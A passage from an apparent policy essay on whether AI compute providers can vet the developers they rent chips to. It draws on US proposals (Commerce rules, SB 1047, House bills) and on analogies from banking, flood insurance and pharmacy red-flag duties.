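Large companies had less to fear from identity checks. In a May 2023 policy paper, Microsoft had proposed know-your-customer duties for powerful AI, modelled on the rules for banks.

Commerce has not answered the coalition's points about AI. An agency normally answers comments on a proposed rule when it issues the final version, and as of late 2026 Commerce has not issued one. The January 2024 notice replies to comments from 2021 and makes some concessions, such as letting providers fit their identity checks to their size and risks, but the 2021 plan did not include the training reports. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 order behind the training reports, but not the 2021 order behind the identity checks.

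### California's computing clusters

California's legislature passed a broader AI safety bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. One section dealt with companies that operate large computing clusters, and it applied to American and foreign customers alike. Whenever a customer used enough computing power to train a "covered model", the operator would have had to:

- record who the customer was, how it paid and what business purpose it had
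- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model, and do so again before each repeat use
- keep a log of the internet addresses from which the customer connected, and when
- keep records of its compliance for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request
- be able to shut down promptly all the resources that the customer was using to train or run models.

Most of these duties are identification and record keeping. Assessing a customer's intent takes some judgment, but providers only have to decide whether the customer plans to train a model above a certain size. Until 2027, a covered model meant one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Further training of a covered model would create another covered model if the training used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost over $10 million.

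At 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, Larkfield's run would fall just under that second threshold, but it would go over if Larkfield's engineers got a sixth more work out of the same chips. The provider knows how many chips it has rented out and for how long, but it is less sure how efficiently Larkfield uses them. It would also need to know whether Heron was already a covered model. Larkfield could answer both questions in an email, and the provider could at least check that the answers were consistent with the size of the order. A limit written in chip-days for each type of chip would have been even easier to apply.

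The shutdown duty is odder because the section required the operator to be able to cut the customer off but did not specify when it should. Presumably the operator would act on a court order or at the developer's request. If it was supposed to decide for itself that a model had become dangerous, the bill gave it no standard for doing so.

The same bill would have required developers to write a safety and security protocol and, from 2026, to hire an outside auditor every year. It did not require cluster operators to ask for the auditor's report before supplying chips, though such a requirement would have come close to a credential check. An operator that had correctly found that Larkfield was about to train a covered model could still have rented it the chips, whatever the state of Larkfield's protocol.

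Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting among other things that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed its successor, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. SB 53 kept the plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute but dropped all the duties SB 1047 would have placed on operators of computing clusters. Providers in California can now check whether a large developer has published a framework, which shows only that the developer wrote one, but SB 53 does not require them to check.

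### Three House bills in 2026

Congress has been concerned about Chinese companies renting chips they are not allowed to buy. The U.S. House of Representatives' *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026) is a draft bill dated 11 January 2026 and sponsored by Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey. It would direct the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. If a customer was associated with a "specified foreign entity", the provider would pass the verification to the intelligence agencies and the federal cybersecurity agency. The tax code defines this term mainly by government lists and by who owns or controls a company.

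Commerce would then work with those agencies to find out whether the customer was using the service for cyberattacks, and would ban the customer if it was. The provider would only have to establish who the customer is, though it might have trouble deciding who counts as "associated" with a listed company. According to its title, the draft is meant to find out whether such entities are training AI models in American data centres. But its operative clauses never mention training, so a provider could comply without knowing whether its customer was training a model or hosting a website.

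The following day the House voted 369 to 22 to pass a different bill, the Remote Access Security Act, according to Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). It would let Commerce apply export controls to remote use of restricted chips, so a provider might need a government licence before serving certain foreign customers. The bill still needed the Senate's approval and the president's signature, as *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026) notes. Such a licence would be a credential showing that the government had allowed the customer to use American chips, but it would not certify that the customer's model was safe.

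In June, Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, announced the Cloud Security Act. Current law generally forbids cloud companies to give customers' content or records to the government, according to a press release from Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026). The bill would create an exception allowing providers to voluntarily tell Commerce when they suspect misuse by customers associated with US adversaries.

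In the same release, however, Moolenaar says the bill will "require" providers to verify their users' identity. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* also reported that it would impose know-your-customer rules, in words that match the title of the January draft. The official record supports the voluntary version. The formal title of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Cloud Security Act* (2026) refers only to exceptions for notifying the government about certain foreign entities, and the record lists the federal law on disclosing customers' communications and records among the provisions the bill concerns. The House referred the bill to the Judiciary Committee on 30 June.

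Gottheimer's January draft requires a provider to check customers' identities but not to form a view about what they are doing. His June bill requires no checks, but a provider that wants to report a customer must decide for itself what looks suspicious. For instance, it might notice that a customer registered in Singapore pays from an account in China and wants far more chips than its business seems to need. Noticing this takes commercial experience but no knowledge of AI safety. Because reporting is optional, a provider may also say nothing in order to keep the sale.

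The exception would not help a provider with doubts about an American developer. Suppose the provider's records showed that Larkfield, which has no foreign connections, was using three times as many chips as its safety case allowed for. The provider would be competent to recognise this warning sign, but the Cloud Security Act would give it no new permission to tell Commerce.

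## Banks: checking documents, relying on others and judging a customer's legality

Egan and Heim's scheme and the Commerce Department's proposal both borrowed from the rules on how banks identify their customers. Banks' other checking duties differ greatly in how much judgment they require. Banks routinely pay exporters under letters of credit, which only requires them to read documents. But a bank that opens an account for a cannabis shop has to form a view on whether the shop is breaking the law, and about nine in ten US banks and credit unions reported no cannabis customers in 2024.

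### Letters of credit

An exporter doesn't want to ship goods before it is sure of payment, and an importer doesn't want to pay for goods that may never be shipped. With a letter of credit, the importer's bank promises to pay the exporter once the exporter hands over specified documents. Most letters of credit adopt rules from the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business organisation in Paris. The current version is *Uniform Customs and Practice for Documentary Credits* (2007), known as UCP 600. Article 5 states that "banks deal with documents and not with goods, services or performance".

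Suppose an importer in Boston buys 2,000 sacks of coffee from an exporter in Santos, Brazil, for $600,000, including freight and insurance.

1. The importer's bank issues a letter of credit that lists the papers it wants: an invoice, an insurance document and a bill of lading (the carrier's receipt for the cargo) showing shipment by 15 March.
2. On 12 March the exporter loads sealed containers onto a ship. The carrier has not looked inside, so its bill of lading describes the containers as "said by shipper to contain" 2,000 sacks of coffee. UCP 600 allows this wording.
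3. The exporter presents the papers to the bank by 2 April, 21 days after shipment.
4. The bank has up to five banking days to examine them. It checks that the shipping date is in time, that the insurance covers at least $660,000 (110% of the value), that the bill of lading has no note of damaged goods or packaging, and that no paper contradicts another.
5. The papers are in order, so the bank must pay, and the importer must reimburse it.
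6. The ship arrives, and half the coffee is mouldy.

The bank has done everything it had to do. Under article 34, it isn't responsible for the quality of the goods, whether they exist, or even whether the papers are genuine. The importer can sue the exporter over the coffee but can't recover the money from the bank.

The importer could have protected itself by also requiring a certificate from a named inspection company that had opened the containers. The bank would then have checked the certificate, still without knowing anything about coffee. But if the letter of credit asks for a certificate from a "competent" inspector, the bank has to accept one from anybody except the exporter. If it requires the coffee to be sound but names no document that would show this, the bank ignores the requirement. A law that told compute providers to supply only "safe" developers, without naming a credential,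 would impose the same kind of condition, but a court would be unlikely to let the providers ignore it.

UCP 600 contains no exception for fraud, so national law supplies one. The classic American case is *Sztejn v. J. Henry Schroder Banking Corporation*, decided in New York in 1941. A buyer of bristles from India alleged that the seller had filled fifty crates with cow hair and rubbish, then obtained documents describing them as bristles. The court let the buyer's suit to block payment go ahead. It distinguished the alleged fraud from an ordinary dispute over quality and noted that the bank had heard of the fraud before paying.

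Under section 5-109 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the model law that US states have adopted, a bank may refuse to pay if a required document is forged or materially fraudulent, or if payment would help the exporter commit a material fraud. The bank may also pay if it acts in good faith, and it must still pay certain innocent parties, such as another bank that has already paid the exporter in good faith. To stop the payment, an importer can go to court and show that it is more likely than not to prove the fraud. The bank therefore never has to investigate the cargo. The importer would probably win if the exporter had knowingly filled the containers with sawdust, but not normally if the coffee was mouldy.

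English law is narrower. In a 1982 House of Lords case, a bill of lading gave the shipping date as 15 December, the last day allowed, but the goods had been loaded on the 16th. A loading broker had entered the false date without the seller's knowledge. The Lords held that the bank should have paid.

A letter of credit works with so little checking partly because the importer chooses the required documents and bears the loss if it chooses badly. The people Heron might harm have no say in which documents Larkfield's provider checks, so a regulator would have to choose well for them.

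### Flood zones

In communities that take part in the national flood insurance programme, a US lender may not lend against a building in a high-risk flood area unless the building has flood insurance. Deciding which land is likely to flood takes hydrologists, but the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) has already done this and published maps. The lender only has to find the building on the map and record its flood zone and the map's number and date on a standard form.

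Lenders can pay another firm to do even that. Under the U.S. Code's *Standard hazard determination forms*, a lender may use an outsider's determination "only to the extent such person guarantees the accuracy of the information". A firm can give this guarantee because two careful firms with the same address and map should reach the same answer. No evaluator could sensibly guarantee that Heron will not help an amateur make a virus, but an engineering firm with access to the billing records could probably guarantee how many chips Larkfield had used.

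A lender can be stricter than the official flood map but not more lenient, even when the map is wrong. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many US banks, acknowledges in its *Consumer Compliance Examination Manual* (2023) that flood maps do not reflect every rise in the ground. The owner of a house on a small hill inside a flood zone can ask FEMA to amend the map, which usually takes four to six weeks. Until FEMA does so, the lender can't waive the insurance based on its own measurements. After FEMA removes the house from the zone, the lender may still require insurance if it thinks this is prudent.

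The statute also contains a safe harbour, meaning protection from liability for a checker that has followed the prescribed steps in good faith. A lender that extends or buys a loan may reuse a determination up to seven years old and is not liable for errors in it, unless FEMA has since redrawn the map to put the building in a flood zone. Seven years is reasonable for a house, but Larkfield's evaluation results could be out of date after ten weeks of training.

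Private flood insurance shows how regulators can replace a hard judgment with an easy one. A lender must accept a private policy if, among other things, its coverage is at least as broad as the government's standard policy. Checking this means comparing definitions, deductibles and exclusions, which few loan officers would do well. Regulators therefore let the lender accept a policy "without further review" if it contains a set sentence declaring that it meets the federal definition. The insurer writes that sentence and wants to make the sale, but it also needs a state insurance regulator's approval to do business.

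The lender may also accept a policy that falls outside the definition. It must then judge for itself whether the policy protects the loan well enough, considering such things as the insurer's solvency, and put its conclusion in writing. This review is substantive, but lenders understand the question and have a strong reason to get the answer right because their own money is at risk.

### Identifying the customer

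The eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks* is the source of the "reasonable belief" test that Commerce wanted to apply to cloud providers. Before opening an account, a bank must obtain the customer's name, address and identification number, plus a date of birth if the customer is a person. It must then verify enough of this information to form a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer is, and compare the name with government lists of suspected terrorists. It must also have procedures for refusing or closing an account when it cannot verify the customer's identity.

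A bank may rely on another financial institution to carry out these steps for a customer they share, on three conditions:

- The reliance is reasonable under the circumstances.
- The other institution is legally required to have an anti-money-laundering programme, and a federal financial regulator supervises it.
- The other institution signs a contract that requires it to certify every year that it has put its programme into effect and will carry out the bank's identification steps.

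Under this rule, a bank could rely on a stockbroker but not on a law firm, however careful the firm was. It also could not rely on a bank that has no federal financial regulator. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which administers the rules against money laundering, extended the programme requirement to such banks in *Customer Identification Programs, Anti-Money Laundering Programs, and Beneficial Ownership Requirements for Banks* (2020), but they still lack the federal supervisor that the rule requires.

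When the Treasury and the banking regulators issued the identification rule in 2003, they said that a bank meeting all the conditions would not be responsible if the other institution did its part badly. A bank that knew the stockbroker was skipping checks could not use this protection, because relying on the stockbroker would not have been reasonable. A similar arrangement would let a small compute provider accept a larger one's identification of Larkfield. But the banking version depends on a regulator that inspects both institutions, and compute providers have no such regulator.

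For a company, the bank must also identify everyone who owns at least a quarter of it and one person who controls it. Under 31 CFR 1010.230, the bank may accept the company's statement of who these people are, unless the bank knows of facts "that would reasonably call into question the reliability" of the statement. The bank must verify the identities of the people named, but not that they own the shares.

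Suppose a company names a retired teacher as its only owner, and her passport is genuine. The bank may accept this unless, for example, its loan files show someone else signing as majority shareholder. The rule therefore requires only a very light check and a response to red flags, so a customer with a consistent false story will often get through. Banks have little to compare the story with. Congress created a federal register of company owners in 2021, but in March 2025 FinCEN exempted US companies from reporting to it.

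### Cannabis businesses

By July 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had legalised cannabis for recreational and medical use, and another 15 states for medical use only. Federal law still prohibits most of the trade. A bank that takes deposits from a state-licensed cannabis shop therefore handles money that federal law treats as the proceeds of crime.

FinCEN's *BSA Expectations Regarding Marijuana-Related Businesses* (2014) explains how a bank can serve such businesses and still meet its reporting duties under the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA), the main US law against money laundering. The bank should confirm with the state that the business has a licence, read its licence application, ask the state what else it knows about the business, learn what the business normally sells and to whom, and keep watching for bad news and odd transactions. It may rely on the state's licence data. These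 steps are a laborious credential check with a red-flag duty.

But the bank should also consider whether the business violates state law or any of eight federal enforcement priorities. These come from a 2013 memorandum in which James Cole, then Deputy Attorney General, told prosecutors which cannabis cases to concentrate on. They include keeping cannabis from minors and revenue from cartels, stopping shipments to other states and preventing drugged driving. A bank can notice from deposits that a shop takes in far more cash than its competitors, but it can hardly tell how old the shop's customers are or whether they drive after using cannabis.

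FinCEN listed warning signs to help banks. Banks are well placed to spot some of them, such as deposits that exceed the revenue in a shop's tax returns, or a supposed consulting firm whose cash "smells like marijuana". Others, such as a shop's distance from the nearest school, require the bank to know the details of state law. FinCEN conceded in a footnote that a bank "may not always be well-positioned" to decide whether a business breaches the priorities. It let banks skip the question when they serve the trade only indirectly, for example through a shop's landlord.

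The bank has to file a suspicious activity report whatever it concludes, because federal law makes the money itself suspect. Its conclusion determines which of three labels it puts on the report.

| Label | When the bank uses it | What the report contains |
|---|---|---|
| Marijuana Limited | It reasonably believes the business breaches neither state law nor the priorities | Names, addresses, and a statement that the bank found nothing else suspicious |
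| Marijuana Priority | It reasonably believes the business does breach one of them | Full details of the suspected breach and the transactions |
| Marijuana Termination | It needs to drop the customer to keep its anti-money-laundering programme effective | The reason for ending the relationship |

The Justice Department withdrew Cole's memorandum in January 2018, but FinCEN has kept the guidance, so banks still sort their customers by priorities that the department has formally abandoned. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Banking Services* (2026) that the guidance was still the only federal guidance specifically about banking the cannabis trade as of February 2026. When banks have questions about it, FinCEN officials generally refer them back to the guidance and leave them to interpret it.

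The drug's legal status became more complicated in April 2026, when the Justice Department moved cannabis covered by a state medical licence from Schedule I, the most restricted class of drugs, to Schedule III. Recreational cannabis stayed in Schedule I. Opponents have challenged the change in court, and the government held a hearing over the summer on whether to reschedule the rest. Angell (2026) reports in *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* that the parties filed their final briefs in November and were awaiting the judge's decision. In the meantime, a bank whose customer sells both medical and recreational cannabis may have to work out which money comes from which.

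### Why most banks stay out

About 1,000 banks and credit unions, or about 11% of the roughly 9,000 in the country, filed a Limited or Priority report in 2024, according to GAO. The number rose every year from 2015 to 2019 and has been fairly steady since. FinCEN's count for the last quarter of 2024 is lower, at 816 active filers: 507 banks, 182 credit unions and 127 other financial firms (CRB Monitor News, 2025). This may be partly because banks can report on a continuing customer every 120 days, so a bank with a single cannabis client could file nothing in a given quarter. The Marijuana Herald's *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules* (2025) mistakenly gives 816 as the number of banks alone.

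Both counts probably overstate how many banks willingly serve cannabis businesses. Some filers serve only related businesses, such as law firms and equipment suppliers, and others may have reported a single transaction. But some banks have cannabis customers without knowing it.

Some of the other 89% of banks are in states without a legal cannabis trade, and others may never have had an application. Those that did refuse may have done so because the trade is a federal crime and a bank could in theory face prosecution for serving it, rather than because the duty was too heavy.

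GAO gathered evidence on both explanations from officers of 74 banks and credit unions, holding focus groups with small and medium-sized institutions and interviewing large ones. Among institutions that do not serve cannabis businesses, participants in three of four focus groups and officers at five of six large institutions cited legal and regulatory risk. Participants in three of the four groups also cited the cost of compliance, but only one of the six large institutions did. In the trade press, *Compliance burden key barrier to cannabis banking, GAO finds* (Sanneh, 2026) emphasised the cost of due diligence and reports, while *Government report finds cannabis banking in limbo amid regulatory uncertainty* (ABA Banking Journal, 2026) emphasised regulatory risk.

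The best evidence that legal risk keeps banks away from cannabis businesses is a poll about a federal safe harbour, which would protect banks from liability for serving businesses that comply with state law. Of 25 officers whose institutions stayed out of cannabis banking, 20 thought such a law would probably affect which cannabis businesses their institution would serve. A safe harbour would not by itself remove the due diligence or the reports, so it should make little difference if that work alone were keeping these banks away. Congress has not enacted one. Law360's *Congress Members Reintroduce Cannabis Banking Bill Again* notes that a cannabis banking bill has passed the House seven times but never advanced in the Senate.

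Fear of prosecution doesn't fully explain banks' reluctance to serve the cannabis trade either. GAO found no sign that any bank had been penalised solely for serving it, though the Justice Department could not easily search its own records for such cases. The number of banks reporting cannabis customers also kept rising in 2018 and 2019, after the Justice Department withdrew the Cole memorandum. In seven of nine focus groups and eight of eleven interviews, officers said that a lighter compliance burden would significantly affect their decisions. One bank that already served the trade lacked the staff to take more cannabis customers.

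The reports are required because the trade is illegal, so the two explanations are hard to separate. A lawful trade that also needs heavy checking would be a better test, and an earlier GAO survey, from 2018, comes close to providing one. Roughly 80% of banks along the border with Mexico limited or did not offer accounts to customers they considered at high risk of money laundering, largely because such customers drew heavier oversight. Many of these customers were lawful businesses that handled a lot of cash. The burden of checking can therefore deter banks from serving a whole group of customers even when serving them is legal. For cannabis, the legal risk was probably the larger cause, at least among big banks, but the checking duty contributed.

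Even so, the trade still has some access to banks. Of 48 cannabis owners and managers whom GAO polled, 43 had a business bank account, though GAO recruited them largely through industry associations, so they may be better connected than most. They pay for these accounts, in two cases $100,000 or more a year in fees. They can find banks partly because the United States has so many. An acceptance rate of 11% gives a difficult customer about a thousand choices among 9,000 banks, but would give it only about one among a dozen large compute providers.

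### Suspicious activity reports and the boy who cried wolf

A bank must file a suspicious activity report when a transaction of $5,000 or more gives it reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, that someone is trying to evade the reporting rules, or that the transaction has no lawful purpose. The bank does not have to prove its suspicion, and federal law protects it from being sued by the customer over the report. In October 2024, TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion over failures that included not reporting large numbers of suspicious transactions.

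Előd Takáts, then an economist at the International Monetary Fund, modeled the effects of this imbalance in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2007). In the model, a bank monitors transactions and gets an imperfect idea of which ones are money laundering. It can report a transaction, but it can't fully convey how suspicious the transaction is. The government has limited capacity to investigate. If unreported laundering comes to light, the government fines the bank, because it can't reconstruct afterwards how innocent the transaction looked at the time.

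As a simplified example, suppose a bank has 1,000 unusual transactions. It estimates a 30% chance of laundering for 100 of them and a 1% chance for each of the other 900. Each report costs $200 to prepare, so the bank saves money by filing whenever the chance of laundering, multiplied by the penalty it expects for missing a case, is more than $200.

With an expected penalty of $2,000, the bank files a report when the chance of laundering is above 10%. It reports the 100 most suspicious transactions, of which about 30 are laundering. If investigators have time for 100 reports, they find all 30. With an expected penalty of $40,000, the bank files when the chance is above 0.5%, so it reports all 1,000 transactions. These include about 39 cases of laundering, but investigators can't tell which reports to read, and a random 100 will contain about four. Making the penalty twenty times as high has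 cut the number of cases found from about 30 to about four. The bank also has less reason to monitor carefully, since it will report everything.

But if the penalty is too low, the bank will neither monitor nor report. Takáts therefore suggested reducing excessive fines and charging banks a fee for each report. In the example, a $3,800 fee would raise the cost of a report to $4,000, so the bank would again file only when the chance was above 10%, even with the $40,000 penalty. As evidence, Takáts noted that after the Patriot Act of 2001, the number of reports in the United States rose quickly while prosecutions for money laundering fell. That fits the model, although prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases.

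US financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. Banks tend to argue that the authorities ignore most of them. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, published a survey of 19 banks that had filed more than 640,000 reports in a year. Among the banks that tracked law enforcement's responses, a median of 4% of reports led to any follow-up.

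The authorities point to how often investigators use the database. GAO reported in 2020 that about 72% of investigators and other staff surveyed at six federal law-enforcement agencies had used some kind of bank report in their work. IRS criminal investigators say the main suspect had appeared in a related report in about 87% of the cases they recommended for prosecution in fiscal years 2022 to 2024.

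These figures are compatible. An investigator can search the database and find a three-year-old report useful without calling the bank, so 4% probably understates the reports' usefulness. But when banks file millions of reports, many suspects will appear in one by chance or for minor reasons, so 87% is weak evidence of how many cases the reports started or helped to solve. Searchable records also weaken Takáts's mechanism somewhat, because an investigator who already has a name doesn't need to pick reports at random. The problem remains for an investigator relying on the reports to find new suspects.

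The authorities have partly accepted the complaint about volume. In October 2025 FinCEN and the banking regulators told banks that cash transactions close to the $10,000 reporting limit do not by themselves require a suspicious activity report. They also said that banks need not document every decision not to file one.

Cannabis reports look like an extreme case of crying wolf. About 80% are Limited reports, according to The Marijuana Herald, and another 13% are Termination reports. In most reports, then, the bank is telling FinCEN that it has a cannabis business as a customer and has noticed nothing else wrong. The law firm Harris Sliwoski says in *Cannabis Banking* that the reporting duties seem "pointless". The labels still help if banks sort the reports well, because investigators can set the Limited reports aside and begin with the Priority ones.

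Compute providers could use labels in the same way if a law required them to report large training runs. A provider could reliably identify customers who had used more chips than their licences allowed. If it also had to label customers whose safety cases seemed weak, it would have little basis for choosing them, and a provider that feared a fine for missing one would be wise to give every customer that label.

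## Pharmacies: a valid prescription and the duty to doubt it

A US pharmacist who fills a prescription for oxycodone, a strong opioid painkiller, relies on other people for most of what makes the prescription valid. A doctor has examined and diagnosed the patient, a state board has licensed the doctor, and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) has registered the doctor to prescribe controlled substances, drugs the law restricts because people abuse them. The pharmacist can look up the licence and the registration but has to take the diagnosis on trust.

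A compute provider that checked Larkfield's licence would rely on the regulator in much the same way. But since the early 1970s, US pharmacists have also had a duty to doubt some prescriptions even when all the credentials are valid.

### What a registration number proves

Each registered prescriber has a DEA number, which must appear on every prescription for a controlled substance. It consists of two letters and seven digits, the last of which is a check digit calculated from the other six. A doctor named Rowe, for example, might have the number BR3815276.

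1. Add the first, third and fifth digits: 3 + 1 + 2 = 6.
2. Add the second, fourth and sixth digits and double the result: 8 + 5 + 7 = 20, which doubles to 40.
3. Add the two results: 6 + 40 = 46. The last digit of this total, 6, should match the last digit of the DEA number, and it does.

The test catches many copying errors, but not all. If a technician misread the 8 as a 3, the total would be 36, and the wrong number would still pass. A forger who knows the rule can make up a passing number in a minute, and one who doesn't has a one-in-ten chance with random digits. Passing the test shows only that the number is well formed, not that DEA issued it, that it belongs to Rowe, or that Rowe wrote the prescription.

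The digits also stay the same when DEA cancels a registration, so a pharmacy needs current records. DEA's *Holiday CVS, L.L.C.* decision (2012) describes two CVS pharmacies in Sanford, Florida. Dr Anthony Wicks's registration expired at the end of May 2011, and the stores filled 55 of his oxycodone prescriptions in June and July. DEA had revoked Dr Ronald Lynch's registration in January for improper prescribing. The stores filled 45 prescriptions he wrote after the revocation, and one store was still filling them in September.

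CVS argued that its pharmacists relied on a company database. A contractor collected registration data from the government weekly and sent it to CVS weekly, so a change could take about two weeks to reach the stores. DEA accepted that the delay might excuse some of the Wicks prescriptions, but not the Lynch ones, because DEA had published Lynch's revocation months earlier. An investigator had also told CVS in December 2010 that pharmacies could check registrations on DEA's website, and CVS's representatives replied that its pharmacies had no internet access.

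### The corresponding responsibility

Under the eCFR's *Purpose of issue of prescription*, a prescription for a controlled substance is valid only if a practitioner issues it for a legitimate medical purpose in the usual course of professional practice. The prescriber is responsible for this, but "a corresponding responsibility rests with the pharmacist who fills the prescription". A pharmacist who knowingly fills an invalid prescription can face civil or criminal penalties, and the pharmacy can lose its DEA registration.

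A pharmacist can act "knowingly" without being certain that a prescription is invalid. FDA Law Blog's *Identifying and Resolving Red Flags* (2022) explains that DEA applies the duty to a pharmacist who "knows or has reason to know" that a prescription is invalid, and that DEA's decisions have gradually turned this into a duty to resolve red flags before dispensing. In the CVS case, the government had to prove that the store dispensed a controlled drug, that its staff noticed or should have noticed a red flag, and that they did not resolve it first.

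A pharmacist can sometimes resolve a red flag by checking the patient's identification or phoning the doctor. But calling helps little if the doctor is part of the scheme, and in 1979 a federal appeals court held that a pharmacist could be liable even after the doctor had confirmed the prescription.

Florida had many such doctors at the time. They worked in "pill mills", clinics that sold opioid prescriptions to almost anyone who paid. In 2010 the state stopped doctors from handing more than three days' supply of drugs like oxycodone directly to patients who paid for themselves, which sent those patients to ordinary pharmacies. The red flags at the two CVS stores required different kinds of knowledge:

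| What staff needed in order to notice | Red flags at the two stores |
|---|---|
| What they could see and hear at the counter | Patients from Kentucky and Tennessee with prescriptions from doctors in South Florida, 200 miles or more from the store; large cash payments by people who were mostly unemployed; several patients from one small town, or even one address, on the same day; requests for "blues", a street name for 30 mg oxycodone tablets |
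| The pharmacy's own records | The same drugs in the same quantities for nearly all of one doctor's patients; the same diagnosis code on 16 of the 18 prescriptions he wrote one day |
| Training in medicines | Oxycodone together with alprazolam, an anxiety drug, and carisoprodol, a muscle relaxant, a mixture that drug abusers seek out; oxycodone tablets of both 15 mg and 30 mg for one patient, who could have snapped the larger ones in half |

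The government's expert witness, pharmacy professor Paul Doering, thought nothing could explain away some of these combinations, but he acknowledged that the oxycodone doses were within therapeutic limits. A doctor shown only one of the prescriptions might have seen little wrong with it. But a clerk could have checked a map and asked why someone from Kentucky had gone to Fort Lauderdale for a painkiller prescription and then to Sanford to fill it.

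CVS objected that Doering had found fault with only about 50 of more than 25,000 prescriptions and had not looked at the paper originals. Fifty examples can't show how much of the stores' trade was improper, but DEA needed only to show that the pharmacists had repeatedly filled prescriptions they should have refused. DEA revoked both stores' registrations. In 2015 CVS agreed to pay $22 million over two of its Sanford stores, according to DEA's *United States Reaches $22 Million Settlement Agreement With CVS* (2015).

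### "Not trained to diagnose"

The pharmacist in charge of one of the stores gave investigators a defence that a compute provider might also use. She said she had not been trained to diagnose. She thought the pharmacy should be able to trust a doctor's prescription if her staff could confirm that the doctor had a state licence and a DEA registration.

She was right that she couldn't diagnose the patients, but she sorted them without a diagnosis. Every morning she set a limit on how many oxycodone prescriptions the store would fill, and once the store reached it, staff told customers that the drug was out of stock. Customers learned to arrive at 8:02. She explained that she was keeping some tablets back for her "real pain patients". When an investigator suggested that the others might be selling their pills, she answered, "I know." Yet she kept filling prescriptions for people she believed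 were not real patients.

A compute provider could be in the same position. It might truthfully say that it can't judge whether Heron could help an amateur make a virus, but that wouldn't excuse supplying 60,000 chips on a licence for 20,000.

Pharmacists, however, had past cases to learn from. The DEA had been publishing decisions about patients who travelled long distances and about these drug mixtures since at least 2008, and its investigators had described the warning signs to CVS in person in December 2010. Compute providers have no comparable history of dangerous training runs. They could recognise an order that conflicts with a licence, but it would be much harder to list the signs that a properly licensed developer's model is dangerous.

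### Isotretinoin and the pregnancy test

For isotretinoin, a drug for severe acne that can cause serious birth defects, the pharmacist has much less to judge. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, allows its sale only through a programme called iPLEDGE. iPLEDGE REMS's *Pharmacist Guide* (2023) sets out the steps for a patient who can become pregnant:

1. The doctor enrols the patient, explains the risks, and enters into a central system the two forms of contraception that the patient is using.
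2. The patient takes a pregnancy test, and the doctor enters the result.
3. The patient answers questions about preventing pregnancy and enters the same two forms of contraception. The main one must match the doctor's entry.
4. The pharmacist requests an authorisation. If everything is in order, the system returns an authorisation number and a last date for handing over the drug. The patient has seven days, counting the day of the pregnancy test as the first.
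5. The pharmacist records the number and dispenses no more than 30 days' supply.

The pharmacist never sees the pregnancy test and doesn't have to decide whether the patient is pregnant or the contraception is adequate. But a pharmacy that dispenses without an authorisation faces a 90-day suspension from the programme.

Because the check is simple, it depends on what the doctor enters. According to FDA's *Questions and Answers on the iPLEDGE REMS*, doctors who let patients test themselves at home must try to minimise falsified results. If a patient sent in a photograph of a friend's negative pregnancy test and the doctor accepted it, the pharmacist would receive a valid authorisation. IPMG's *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)* (2023), a briefing by the drug's manufacturers, charts pregnancy rates among patients with authorisations from 2006 to 2021, so the programme has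 not prevented every pregnancy.

A failure in a central system can also block all its users at once. When iPLEDGE changed administrators in December 2021, FDA warned patients whose authorisations would expire on 11 or 12 December to collect their prescriptions by the 10th. The new website opened on the 13th, and many doctors, pharmacists and patients then had trouble getting into their accounts. A registry of compute licences could fail in the same way and hold up every large order in the country.

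FDA has since made the programme less burdensome. It approved further changes on 9 February 2026, due to take full effect around August, according to Pharmacally's *What's New in the FDA's iPLEDGE REMS Update for Isotretinoin*. Pharmacy Times reports that patients who cannot become pregnant no longer have to collect the drug within 30 days.

iPLEDGE asks little of pharmacists because it breaks the danger down into facts that somebody else can establish first. A pregnancy test has a yes-or-no answer, doctors agree on what it means, and they know roughly how soon it goes out of date. Larkfield's 200 questions about laboratory mistakes have none of these advantages. A regulator could still issue Larkfield a short-lived authorisation for each training run, and the provider could check it as easily as a pharmacist does, but the regulator would have a much harder decision to make before issuing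 it.

### Certificates for buying the drugs

Pharmacies need credentials to buy controlled drugs as well as to dispense them. For drugs in Schedule II, the most tightly controlled class with an accepted medical use, a pharmacy that orders electronically signs the order with a digital certificate from DEA. The supplier then has to make four checks, which Chan Robles' *Requirements for recipients of digitally signed orders* reproduces from the federal rules:

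- The signature is valid and nobody has altered the order.
- The certificate had not expired when the buyer signed.
- The certificate is not on DEA's list of revoked certificates.
- The certificate gives the buyer authority to order this drug.

Each certificate covers only the drug classes in the buyer's registration, according to the copy of the rules on CustomsMobile, and DEA says the certificate expires when the registration does. If a pharmacy restricts an employee to fewer drugs than its registration allows, the pharmacy has to enforce that restriction itself, so the supplier doesn't need to know about it. The supplier may reuse a saved copy of the revocation list until that copy expires. A similar limit on CVS's database would have forced the company to notice Lynch's revocation much sooner.

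Software can make all four checks almost instantly, and a compute provider could check a digital licence in the same way. But the four checks don't test whether the pharmacy has any use for so many pills.

### Kermit, West Virginia

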